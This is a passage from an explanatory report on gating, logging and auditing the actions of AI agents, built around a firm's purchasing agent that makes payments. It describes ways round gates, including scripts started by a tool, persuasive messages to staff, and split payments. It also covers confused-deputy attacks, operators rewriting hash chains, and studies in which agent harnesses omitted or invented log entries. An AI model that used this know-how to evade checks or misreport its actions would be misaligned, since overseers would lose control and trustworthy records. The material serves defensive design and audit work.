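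The checks run in a fixed order. When the purchasing agent asks to pay 4,200 euros, the function first checks that the passport is active and lists payments among the agent's capabilities. It then looks up the payment policy and denies the request if there is none. Next, it compares the passport's assurance level with the policy's minimum. This level records how thoroughly someone has verified who is behind the agent, from an unchecked claim up to bank statements. The function then evaluates the rules, which are conditions that trigger a denial, such as an amount above the limit. If no rule triggers a denial, the decision is "escalate" when the passport requires approval and "allow" when it does not.

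This order does not quite reproduce the firm's scheme. The function denies a payment over the limit before reaching the approval step, so an officer never considers it. Approval is also a single flag in the passport, so it is hard to require a signature for large payments but not for small ones. The reference software does not yet implement escalation, and Uchibeke notes that firms that need it currently build it into their own applications.

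The function should have five properties:

- **Determinism:** the same inputs always give the same decision. The rules contain only comparisons and list look-ups, without loops, so evaluation always finishes. If someone types a limit of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the gate will be consistently wrong.
- **Completeness:** every valid input gets a decision. This is separate from the completeness of a log, which concerns whether every relevant event was recorded.
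- **Fail-closed behaviour:** an expired passport or a missing policy leads to a denial.
- **Non-bypassability:** the tool call cannot run unless the decision is allow.
- **Auditability:** every decision produces a signed entry. In the reference software the decision goes out before the entry reaches storage, so a crash at the wrong moment could leave a payment with no stored entry.

Non-bypassability differs from the other properties because the function cannot provide it. Uchibeke argues for it only by assuming that the agent's framework runs the check before every tool call. If an update removed that step, the function would be unchanged but the agent would be uncontrolled. This is the same requirement as complete mediation, and it depends on how the gate is installed.

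The function also evaluates each call separately, so it cannot enforce the daily cap in Uchibeke's sample permission file. Enforcing the cap would require a running total, which only a draft of the next version provides. Operators should therefore check whether the software that reads a permission file has the information it needs to apply each limit.

### Binding a grant to exact arguments

Suppose the finance officer approves the 4,200-euro repair by signing a grant that says only "payment". The agent could attach the same grant to a request to send 42,000 euros to another account, perhaps because it was following a forged invoice. The gate would make the payment because the signature is genuine. The grant authorizes any payment the agent requests, although the officer thought she was approving one repair.

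A safe grant has to name the payee's account, the amount, the currency and the invoice. Fatmi describes a way to tie a grant to one request, which for the repair would work like this:

1. The agent submits the payment request with all its arguments.
2. The gate rewrites the request in a canonical form with a fixed order of fields and fixed formats, so that "4200" and "4,200.00" become the same text.
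3. The gate computes a hash of that text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
4. The officer reads the payee and amount taken from the canonical form, and the approval produces a signed grant that contains the hash and an expiry date.
5. When the agent presents the grant, the program that executes payments recomputes the hash from the request in front of it. It pays only if the hashes match and the signature and date are valid.

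If the agent changes one digit of the account number after approval, the hash no longer matches. Fatmi's grants also contain the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's state, so a grant issued under last week's rules fails once the firm tightens them.

Rewriting a request into canonical text can remove details that affect what the executing program does. In Fatmi's worked example, three versions of an email request produce the same hash, although one lists its fields in a different order and another has an extra space and an empty field. These differences are harmless, but if the rewriting also dropped a second recipient that the email program would still use, the officer would approve an email to one person and the program would send it to two. The executing program should therefore receive only the canonical text, not the agent's original request.

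The design also treats identical requests as one request, which prevents a double payment when the agent sends an invoice twice. However, if the requests for a monthly rent of 900 euros don't include an invoice number or the month, March's request has the same hash as February's, and the gate may treat it as a duplicate.

A firm can also bind a grant too tightly. If the repair firm adds 12 euros for delivery, a grant for exactly 4,200 euros no longer covers the payment, and the officer has to sign again. A grant for up to 4,300 euros to the same account and invoice would avoid the second signature and put at most 100 extra euros at risk.

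### Six places to put the gate

A gate's placement determines what information it has and who could defeat it. The most useful question about each placement is who can carry out an action once the agent has requested it.

| Placement | What it can check | What it misses | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | Tool name and all arguments | Programs that a tool starts, and any path around the check | The framework and the team that maintains the agent |
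| Gateway that alone holds the credentials | All arguments of requests to the systems behind it | Local effects and systems with other ways in | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Hardware-bound signer | Service, action and mandate for each signed request | Actions that need no signature, and misuse within the mandate | The hardware maker, the machine's administrator and the approver |
| Network boundary or isolated machine | Destinations, files and processes | Usually the amount and payee inside permitted traffic | Whoever maintains the isolation and its rules |
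| Counterparty, such as a bank | The transaction itself, by whatever route it arrives | Dealings with anyone else, and the reason for the payment | The counterparty |
| Compute licence | Amount of computing, model and expiry date | What the agent does with the computing | The chip maker and the holder of the signing key |

A check inside the agent's software is easy to add and has access to the full request. Several coding agents offer a hook, where an outside program can approve or refuse a command before it runs. But the agent's software still holds the credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the most common kind of check and structurally the weakest, because the same team changes the agent and its check in the same release, under the same deadline. Another weakness, according to NVIDIA security guidance cited by Uchibeke, is that once a tool starts a second program, the application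 can no longer monitor what that program does. For example, the check might allow the purchasing agent to run a reporting script, and the script might then send a payment.

A gateway holds the credentials instead of the agent, so the agent gains nothing by skipping the check. But the gateway has to read the arguments of each action. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that ordinary gateways permit or deny a route, such as "may contact the payments service", when the firm cares about the amount and the recipient. Reading the arguments reduces privacy, because a gateway that checks salary payments receives everyone's salary, and a rule that denies by default does not limit what it receives. The gateway can also check an off switch before every action, so an operator who withdraws an agent's authority stops its next payment without waiting for a credential to expire.

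Because the gateway has more power than the agents that call it, one of them may trick it into misusing that power, a problem known as the confused deputy. Suppose a marketing agent, which may not make payments, asks the purchasing agent to pay a designer. If the gateway checks only the purchasing agent's rights, the payment goes through. Tallam proposes that the gateway check the whole chain of delegation and allow only what every member may do. This is the intersection C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ, where each C is one member's set of permissions. The marketing agent's set contains no payments, so the gateway would block the payment.

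The third placement puts the power to act in a separate signing device. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) adapts passkeys, the cryptographic keys that let people log in to websites without a password. A background program outside the agent's control keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware and signs requests on the agent's behalf. A person first uses their own passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When an action needs approval, the person receives a summary on their own device and signs a hash that covers only that action.

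The software that launches the agent, not the model, supplies the service's address, which it takes from the live connection. If a forged invoice leads the agent to a fake bank website, the signer has no key for that address and cannot sign. The design cannot stop someone with administrator rights on the machine, and most desktop systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

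NVIDIA's NemoClaw, announced in March 2026, controls agents at the network boundary. It restricts which network addresses an agent can contact and which files it can write, and runs its policy engine in a separate process. This catches a script that tries to send data to an unknown server, which a check inside the agent may miss. Boundary controls are weaker against harmful actions that use permitted connections. In Uchibeke's example, an agent with a $100 limit charges $500 through a payment service it is allowed to contact, and an isolated environment lets the charge through. A boundary control can do better if it has a map from requests to the actions they perform. The research system ceLLMate uses such a map for each site that a browser agent visits, but somebody has to write the maps and update them as the sites change.

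The bank is a stronger gate than any component the firm owns, because money cannot leave the account unless the bank sends it. Ganesan specifies what a service should verify, and a bank could apply the same list to a payment mandate. It would check that the agent's key is registered and not revoked, that the request is fresh and meant for this bank, that the mandate is still valid and permits the payment, and that any officer's approval the mandate requires is attached. It would also check a counter that rises with every signature, because a number that fails to rise suggests someone has copied the key. A thief who took over the firm's own gateway would still need the officer's signature to pay out 4,200 euros. But the bank does not know whether the repair took place, and its check does not cover any account the firm holds elsewhere. Each bank and supplier would also have to adopt the scheme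 separately.

A compute licence controls whether the agent can run at all. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a signed file that names a model, a computing budget and a period of validity. The chip checks the licence without a network connection and stops when the budget or the period runs out. The people an agent affects contribute money towards running or halting it, and each side's support is (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², where each c is one person's contribution. Five supporters who give 4 each produce a score of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces 36. The agent can run even though the opponent gave more than the supporters combined, provided the support also clears a minimum and a required margin. More net support increases the computing budget, up to a ceiling that safety evaluators set and no contribution can raise.

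The licence's computing budget cannot separate the purchasing agent's small payments from its large ones, because a payment of 40 euros takes about as much computing as one of 40,000. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware can attest how much computing a model used but not whether the result did harm, and they restrict the scheme to agents whose effects are reversible and grow with the amount of computing they use. They also stress that whoever holds the signing key has the authority. A licence sets who may run an agent and for how long, and it would need another gate behind it to control individual actions.

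For payments, the firm's gateway and the bank's check make the best pair. The gateway has access to orders and invoices, the bank controls the only exit from the account, and an attacker would have to get past both. Schneider's result shows that monitors used together enforce every rule that each enforces alone. However, the pair also stops every legitimate payment that either check would wrongly block.

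### What gets past a working gate

Some effects need no credential. The purchasing agent can overwrite a file on its own machine without contacting the bank or any other service, so Ganesan's signer would never receive a request. The agent can also write "the repair firm is threatening to sue, please pay today" to a clerk who has her own access to the bank. If she pays, the gate has nothing to check because the agent only produced text. A gate on outgoing messages would catch some of this, but the agent's ordinary reports to staff can persuade them too. Unregistered agents present a similar problem. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a control that waits for agents to identify themselves governs only those that do.

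Harm can also build up from steps that are each permissible. A cap of 2,000 euros a day stops an agent from splitting one large payment over an afternoon but allows 60,000 euros over a 30-day month. Three purchasing agents with separate totals could together spend 180,000. A gate can in principle enforce limits on these combinations, because a total that exceeds a limit is an identifiable bad event. But someone has to anticipate the combination and give the gate a record that covers all the agents and accounts involved. Tallam proposes that the gate examine an agent's whole plan before the first step. This helps only if the agent then follows the plan, so each step still needs its own check.

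The gate has more difficulty checking conditions that depend on meaning. It can confirm that an invoice has a valid number and a listed supplier, but not that the repair happened or that the price was fair. Joshi and colleagues build some meaning into the rules with a hierarchy of categories. A ban on reading protected health information then covers a children's cancer record because someone has declared such records to be health records, but it does not cover a record filed under the wrong category. For the repair, the firm could require a signed receipt from the workshop manager before payment. The gate would reliably check the signature, and the manager would judge whether the repair was done.

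A gate is even less able to check an agent's intent. Fatmi deliberately excludes intent, arguing that a gate that tried to interpret it would no longer give the same answer every time. An agent would send the same request to pay a listed supplier 900 euros whether it was paying because the order was due or because an attacker wanted the supplier's stock price to rise.

A gate also needs somewhere to attach. Some agent software offers no hook before its actions, and a hook is useless if an attacker controls the software that is supposed to call it. A gateway or a bank can check any action that passes through it without relying on the agent's software. No such checkpoint exists when a person downloads a model with openly published weights and runs it at home on tasks that touch no outside service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty controls on the use of AI models, including methods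 of monitoring and verification as well as blocking, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Commercial technology exists today for most of the twenty, but that readiness assumes a cooperative operator, and regulators would want a gate to hold even when the operator doesn't want it.

The approver may also be the weak point. A finance officer who takes bribes can sign a grant that passes every check, and exact binding only ensures that the payment matches what she approved. Ganesan explicitly leaves knowing approval of harmful actions outside the design. Officers are probably deceived more often than bribed, and the risk of deception depends on who writes the summary they read. If the agent writes it, a forged invoice can influence both the request and the officer's view of it. The gate should therefore generate the summary from the canonical form.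 A second signature helps if the two officers check independently. If each would wrongly approve a given forgery 5% of the time, both would do so 0.25% of the time, but that figure rises towards 5% the more the second officer relies on the first's signature.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The case for a fail-closed gate assumes that doing nothing is safe. For a single action requested during an outage, let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the loss if the gate lets a harmful action through, and B the loss if the gate blocks a legitimate one. Blocking has the lower expected loss when pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B / (H + B).

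One default cannot suit both the agent that makes payments and the agent that closes a valve when pressure rises, because their mistakes have different costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraudulent payment would cost the firm 4,200 euros and a late payment would cost a fee of 40 euros. The gate should then block a payment if the chance of fraud is above about 0.9%. For the valve, suppose that failing to close it could cause a million euros of damage and closing it needlessly would cost 10,000 euros in lost production. The gate should then let the agent close the valve unless the chance that this is unnecessary exceeds 99%.

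The probability p also depends on the default, since a gate that fails open gives attackers a reason to cause outages. The operator can limit the damage by exempting from the check only actions that move the system towards its safe state, so the agent may close the valve without a check but may never open it without one. An attacker who causes an outage can then halt production, which is expensive, but cannot raise the pressure.

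No monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce a deadline such as "close the valve within five seconds of an alarm," because the agent may crash or never send the request. This is true even if the gate fails open. A plant that needs this guarantee must have a separate device that acts by itself, such as a mechanical relief valve.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new database by copying each one and deleting the original, and switches the website to the new database once all the records are moved. If the gate fails just before the switch, the website will still be using the old database, which no longer has the records. The gate could require authorisation for the whole sequence at the start, so that an outage wouldn't interrupt it, or the operator could keep a tested way to undo the completed steps. Tallam lists this kind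 of rollback among the responses a gate should support, but nobody can reliably reverse some steps, such as payments to strangers.

Operators can also make the dilemma rarer by reducing what the gate needs from elsewhere when it decides. Chandra and colleagues separate a slow process that issues licences from a fast local check that never contacts the issuer. The purchasing gate could likewise hold a signed copy of the supplier list that is valid for 24 hours, so the list server could be down for most of a day without delaying the paper invoice. However, if the finance office strikes off a fraudulent supplier, a gate that relies on its copy may keep allowing payments to that supplier for up to 24 hours. A copy valid for ten minutes would shorten that period to ten minutes but make the gate depend on the server almost constantly.

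An emergency stop needs a similar compromise. Chandra and colleagues recommend a pause followed by a review with due process instead of an instant kill switch, partly because people could manipulate a switch that is easy to trigger. A competitor who learned how to set off the purchasing agent's emergency stop could hold up the firm's payments.

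## What a log can prove to an overseer

Some harmful payments get past even a gate that works as designed, and the overseer has to find them in the log afterwards. The purchasing agent's auditor didn't see the payments herself, so she needs to know whether anyone has changed the entries since the gate wrote them (integrity) and whether the gate wrote an entry for every payment (completeness). Cryptography is good for checking integrity, but checking completeness requires an independent record of the payments.

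### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose the gate wrote these three entries in March, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of the much longer real ones:

| No. | Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 10:02. Paper supplier, 640 euros. Listed supplier, under limit. Paid. | 0000 | 7c1e |
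| 2 | 3 March, 10:40. Repair firm, 4,200 euros. No grant. Refused. | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 5 March, 14:15. Repair firm, 4,200 euros. Valid grant. Paid. | b93a | 02df |

*aiAuthZ* uses a typical method. The fingerprint of entry i is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ), where eᵢ is the entry in a canonical form and H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. To check the log, the auditor's software recomputes every fingerprint from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match.

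If someone later changes the 640 euros in entry 1 to 940, the recomputed fingerprint might be 51d0, while the log still has 7c1e. Replacing 7c1e with 51d0 in entry 1 doesn't hide the change, because entry 2 also contains 7c1e. Changing entry 2 to match alters its own fingerprint, which entry 3 contains, and so on to the end of the chain.

An operator who holds the whole chain can make all these corrections in a moment and hand over a chain that passes every check. The operator can also delete the latest entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Without entry 3, the log would look like one from a month with less activity.

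A checkpoint lets the auditor detect whether the operator has rewritten or dropped earlier entries. On the evening of 5 March, the gate sends the auditor the number of entries, three, and the last fingerprint, 02df. If the operator later rewrites entry 1, the third fingerprint will no longer be 02df, and if the operator drops entry 3, the count will be wrong. This works even if the auditor hasn't read any entries when the checkpoint is sent. But a checkpoint protects only the entries that precede it, so monthly checkpoints would give the operator up to a month to rewrite a payment. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, and a month of hourly fingerprints is about 24 kilobytes, so there is little reason to send them less often.

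Danish gambling regulation has a precedent. The Danish tax authority, Skat (2011), specified a service called TamperToken that issues a random key to a gambling company. The company uses the key to compute a seal over a batch of betting data, moves the data to a separate store and sends the seal back to the service. Later technical requirements from the Danish Gambling Authority include the service.

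### Signatures, receipts and heartbeats

A hash chain doesn't show who wrote its entries. An agent with access to the log could add false entries and chain them correctly, so the gate should sign each entry with a key that the agent lacks. In Ganesan's design, the signing device keeps a separate key for this purpose and signs a record whenever it approves or refuses an action. The key changes at intervals, and someone who steals the current key cannot forge earlier records. Each signed request also includes the chain's latest fingerprint, so every bank or supplier that receives a request has a checkpoint for the log.

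The EU AI Act doesn't require tamper-proof logs. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by a developer of log-signing software, notes that Article 12 prescribes no format and doesn't mention tamper-proofing, but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected. That is too strong, because an auditor could still check an unsigned log against bank statements, although her conclusions would then rest mostly on the statements.

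A signature protects against the operator only if the operator cannot use the key. If the firm's administrator controls the gate's key, he can rewrite the chain and sign it again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that an append-only log running in the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but the auditor still has to trust the operator.

An outside log keeper could cheat too, by showing one version of the log to the auditor and another to the firm's insurer. The system in *NovaFabric* (2026) counters this by having independent witnesses jointly sign each checkpoint before anyone relies on it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader scheme called SCITT, a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical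 standards.

SCITT relies on a transparency service, which works somewhat like a notary. The gate signs a statement, such as a checkpoint or a monthly report, and submits it. The service checks the signature and its own published registration rules, adds the statement to a sequence that nobody can reorder or delete from, and returns a signed receipt. The auditor can verify the receipt without contacting the service. Everyone with access to the sequence must see the same sequence, so the firm cannot register one March report for the auditor and show the insurer a different one under the same receipt.

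Birkholz and colleagues wrote the standard for software supply chains, which at least one individual draft submitted to the IETF would adapt to records of agents' actions. They write that registration proves who made a statement but not that it is true, and that an issuer may register some statements and withhold others. They therefore advise recipients to reject any statement without a receipt. A bank could follow this advice by refusing payment orders without a receipt, but an outage at the transparency service would then delay the firm's payments.

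If the log has no entries between two and four on a Friday afternoon, either no invoices arrived or someone had switched the gate off. A heartbeat shows whether the gate was running. Every minute, the gate signs a short message with the number and fingerprint of its latest entry and sends it to an outside party, so two hours of downtime would leave 120 messages missing. Ganesan's design includes a heartbeat because an administrator can stop the signing device, and the missing messages let others prove that there was a gap. They can't tell from the gap alone whether the cause was sabotage or a power cut.

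An overseer also can't use heartbeats to detect payments that bypass the gate. The architecture in *HANSARD* (2026) numbers the entries on each channel separately, so an omitted entry leaves a gap in the numbering, but only on channels that a recorder monitors. If the agent pays with a company card that nobody connected to the gate, the payment leaves no gap.

### Valid but incomplete

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain can expose a false log when the software that writes the log falsifies it. They modified a coding agent's harness to omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and to insert an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 logs because nobody had changed an entry after the harness wrote it. A second log, which the harness could not access, recorded the traffic between harness and model and the programs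 that the harness started. This log exposed all 28 falsifications.

The second log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that ran unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent's own log lacked tool calls that the model had made. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This would be a serious loss for a payments auditor, since rejected requests are often the earliest sign of an attack.

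Comparing a log with a second log detects alterations far better than reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 logs and gave the altered copies and the originals to AI models and to people. The best AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. In a test with the rules fixed beforehand, an automatic comparison with a second log found 64 of 66 alterations and falsely flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. The tasks were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the comparison needed rules for each log format. In a different set, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers read them and extended the list of permitted differences.

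An operator who controls both logs could falsify them. To test for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the second log exactly. The operator cannot alter those copies, but they cover only what passed between the harness and the model. For payments, the closest equivalent is the bank statement, which records the transfer itself.

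Designers of logging systems often acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that explicitly doesn't aim for a complete record. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) assume that the record is complete, with some probability of failure. They support this assumption by giving credentials only to the component that executes actions, which amounts to complete mediation.

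### When an auditor can check a claim

A firm may tell its customers that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks what an auditor would need in order to check such a statement, and calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
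- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The list adapts the conditions under which professional auditors accept an engagement. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet its conditions. An auditable claim about the purchasing agent might be that in March, under version 3 of the payment policy, every transfer above 1,000 euros from the main account had a prior grant. The records would be the bank's statement and the finance office's grant log, and the auditor would apply Zhao's verdicts as the rule.

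An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish one authentic violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

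Auditors already test whether accounts are complete and whether someone approved each payment. Zhao argues that agents make this harder, because an agent often writes the only record of its actions and even of its own approvals. Three conditions follow:

- **Coverage:** the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. A record of every action by a party outside the agent's control is one way to do this.
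- **Authorisation:** independent records must show that a person approved the action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient.
- **Completeness beyond integrity:** valid signatures and an unbroken chain don't count as evidence that the log is complete.

Zhao proves that these conditions are necessary in a model where the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave actions out but never invents any. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. A decision rule is sound if it never supports a false claim and never contradicts a true one.

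The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict. That verdict can't be "supported", which is wrong if the third email was sent, or "contradicted", which is wrong if it wasn't, so it must be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers the same two entries in both cases. A similar argument applies to authorisation. If only the agent's own interface records approvals, the records would be the same whether or not anybody approved.

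An auditor needs much less evidence to contradict a claim than to support it. One authentic email and a complete grant log with no matching grant are enough to contradict it. To support it, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any violation.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is questionable, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent a sentence. Dropping it would not make a log that the agent writes alone more trustworthy, because the log could then mislead in more ways. It would also weaken some contradictions as evidence, since the auditor could no longer treat the agent's own entry as proof that the agent acted. The assumption that the writers are independent matters more in practice. If another team in the same firm runs the mail gateway, both teams answer to the same directors, and a director who wants a clean report could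 pressure them both.

### The case of the external emails

Zhao applies the method to a worked case whose records were constructed for teaching, without running an agent. A firm's document agent summarises the papers in one folder and emails documents. The firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The claim is that every external email with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of this policy.

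Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The case goes through five states of the evidence:

1. The auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step. The claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record what the agent sent.
2. For one email, all three records agree. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and the same fingerprint. This email complied, but the claim also covers all the others.
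3. On 6 March, the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant. The claim is contradicted.
4. For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. This email is undecidable, since the grant may have existed.
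5. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it verifies, but it contains three emails where the gateway recorded four. The fourth email is also undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

In the third state, the agent's own interface recorded a confirmation, but the policy requires a grant from a server that the agent doesn't control. The user may well have clicked "yes" and meant it, though none of the records can show what the user understood when clicking.

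Zhao has not tested the method on real audits, so nobody knows how often auditors would reach the right verdict with it or how many claims would be undecidable. Many claims probably would be undecidable at first. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that runs the agent.

### What a report should contain

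A draft submitted to the IETF reproduces a list of minimum audit fields for agents. The fields include the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the decision on it, the time, and an identifier for matching records. Zhao criticises the list for leaving out the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log entry could contain every listed field and show that a payment was allowed without naming the payee or the amount.

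For the purchasing agent, a useful monthly report would contain:

- the version of the payment policy in force and the date of every change;
- each payment, with payee, account, amount, invoice number, the rule or grant that allowed it, and an identifier that also appears on the bank statement;
- each refusal, with the same details and the reason;
- each override, such as an hour in which someone let payments through unchecked, with that person's name;
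- each outage, including any gap in the heartbeats, and what the gate did during it;
- the number and sum of payments in the log, set against the bank's figures, with an explanation of any difference.

Suppose the log lists 812 payments totaling 301,450 euros, while the bank statement lists 815 transfers totaling 304,100 euros. Someone has to explain the difference of three transfers and 2,650 euros. Equal totals would not prove that the log is accurate, because a missing payment of 500 euros and an invented one of 500 euros cancel out. The auditor should therefore match individual entries in both directions. A transfer on the statement with no log entry points to an omission or a way around the gate. A logged payment that is missing from the statement may be an invention or a transfer that failed.

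### Monthly, continuous or on request

| Delivery | Delay | Cost | Reading load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Up to a month, about two weeks on average | Low, one file a month | One large batch |
| Continuous | Seconds or minutes | High, since both sides need a reliable connection and staff on call | A constant stream that only software can follow |
| On request | No limit, since the overseer may never ask | Lowest until a request arrives | Only what the overseer asks for |

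Sending the data takes little bandwidth. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the record of a task with eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, so records of that size for a thousand payments would take up about a megabyte. Continuous delivery is expensive because it is useful only if someone is available to act on alerts at night. That expense may be justified for an agent that moves millions, but it is hardly justified for one that buys paper.

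If an overseer has to request log entries, the operator learns which ones the overseer is interested in before handing them over, and could alter them first. If the overseer waits, the operator may delete the entries once the legal retention period ends. The Danish Gambling Authority avoids having to ask each time by logging in to the operator's data store itself. Licence applicants provide the username and password it will use on a form called *Information regarding SAFE*.

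Frequent checkpoints make slow delivery much safer. If the auditor receives a fingerprint every hour, the operator has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed, even if the auditor doesn't open the log for weeks. For the purchasing agent, hourly checkpoints, a monthly report, and immediate alerts for overrides and missing heartbeats would probably be enough. These measures don't speed up the discovery of a fraudulent payment that the gate allowed and correctly logged. If the firm wants to find those within a day, someone has to look at the payments every day.

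### How many payments to check

Software can match thousands of log entries with a bank statement in seconds. Some comparisons need a person, for instance when the independent record consists of paper delivery notes. The auditor can then draw a random sample of actions from the independent record and look for each one in the log. If a share p of them is missing from the log, a sample of n finds at least one gap with probability

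1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of an agent's actions are missing from the log, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen actions against it will find at least one gap with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 0.1% are missing, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding a gap, and the auditor would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

The formula assumes that the independent record is complete, because an action missing from both that record and the log can never turn up in the sample. It also assumes that the auditor draws at random from the independent record, not from the log, that the operator doesn't learn the selection in time to fill the gaps, and that the auditor recognises every gap she draws. Finally, it treats the draws as independent, which is nearly true when the record is much longer than the sample. In a shorter record, the chance of finding a gap is somewhat higher than the formula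 gives. For example, with 10 gaps among 1,000 payments, 300 checks find at least one about 97% of the time.

A random sample is as likely to include a payment of 40 euros as one of 40,000. If a dishonest operator hides one large transfer among 10,000 payments, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, so the auditor should check all large payments and sample only the rest. Zhao doesn't address sampling. Under the strict rule, a clean sample of 300 couldn't support a claim about every payment, but it would let the auditor say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the payments are missing from the log.

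### Personal data, trade secrets and unread logs

A log detailed enough for an auditor can do harm if others read it. The purchasing agent's entries show what the firm pays each supplier, which a competitor would like to know, and may include an employee's medical expenses. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends giving different readers separate views of one record, linked by a common identifier for each action. The auditor might see the payee, amount and rule for each payment but not the invoice. A supplier with a complaint would see only the entry about its own payment. But the auditor has to trust whoever produces her view, unless she can check it against the full chain.

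Birkholz and colleagues also allow an issuer to register only the fingerprint of a document that is too sensitive to hand over. The firm could register an invoice's fingerprint and produce the invoice only in a dispute, when anyone could confirm that it was the same document. If the content is short and predictable, though, someone can guess it and check the guess against the fingerprint. With 200 suppliers and amounts up to 1,000 euros, there are about 20 million combinations, and a laptop can quickly test them all. Adding a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. The timing of entries can still reveal information, such as a burst of payments to lawyers before a merger.

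Fingerprints also make it easier to delete personal data while keeping a permanent log. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content of each entry and computes the chain from fingerprints of that content. When the retention period ends, it erases the content but keeps the fingerprints, so an overseer can still verify the chain and the outcome of each decision remains provable. If the content is predictable, the system would also have to erase the random numbers, or someone could recover the content by guessing.

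To protect trade secrets, the operator can deliver a complete but sealed recording. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content by default and can disclose events one at a time. A draft submitted to the IETF likewise separates the right to verify a log from the right to read it. A contract or licence could state when the overseer may open the recording, for example after a reported incident, on a court order, or when the totals don't match the bank's. It should also say who holds the key. An operator with the only copy could claim to have lost it when asked to open the recording, while an overseer with the only copy could read everything at any time. Requiring two keys, one held by the overseer and one by an independent third party, avoids both problems but makes opening the recording slower.

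The most serious objection is that nobody will read the logs. Shi and DiFranzo stress that a log can be evidence in an accountability process but cannot replace it. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records, 2 ways to undo an action, and 1 a way to contest an action. These figures suggest that developers write far more about recording actions than about what happens afterwards. They don't show how common these measures are in practice, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and could not assess undisclosed controls.

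The findings of Dai and colleagues suggest that software should do most of the reading, at least where there is an independent record to compare the log with. At two minutes per entry, the auditor would need about 27 hours to read all 812 payments in the March log. If software matches them with the bank statement and leaves 30 exceptions, she needs one hour at the same pace and can spend more time on the three transfers that nobody logged. The firm also has to give her the authority to demand an explanation for those transfers, in the contract, before the first report arrives.

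## Controlled tests of gates on AI agents

An auditor can find an unlogged transfer only after the money has gone. Before the firm connects its purchasing agent to the bank, it wants to know how many harmful payments the gate will stop and how many legitimate ones it will hold up. Researchers have measured both in simulated offices and banks. In most of these tests, gates stopped the large majority of attacks, and the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by between 0 and about 19 percentage points. However, nearly all of these researchers were testing gates they had built themselves.

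### How a test works

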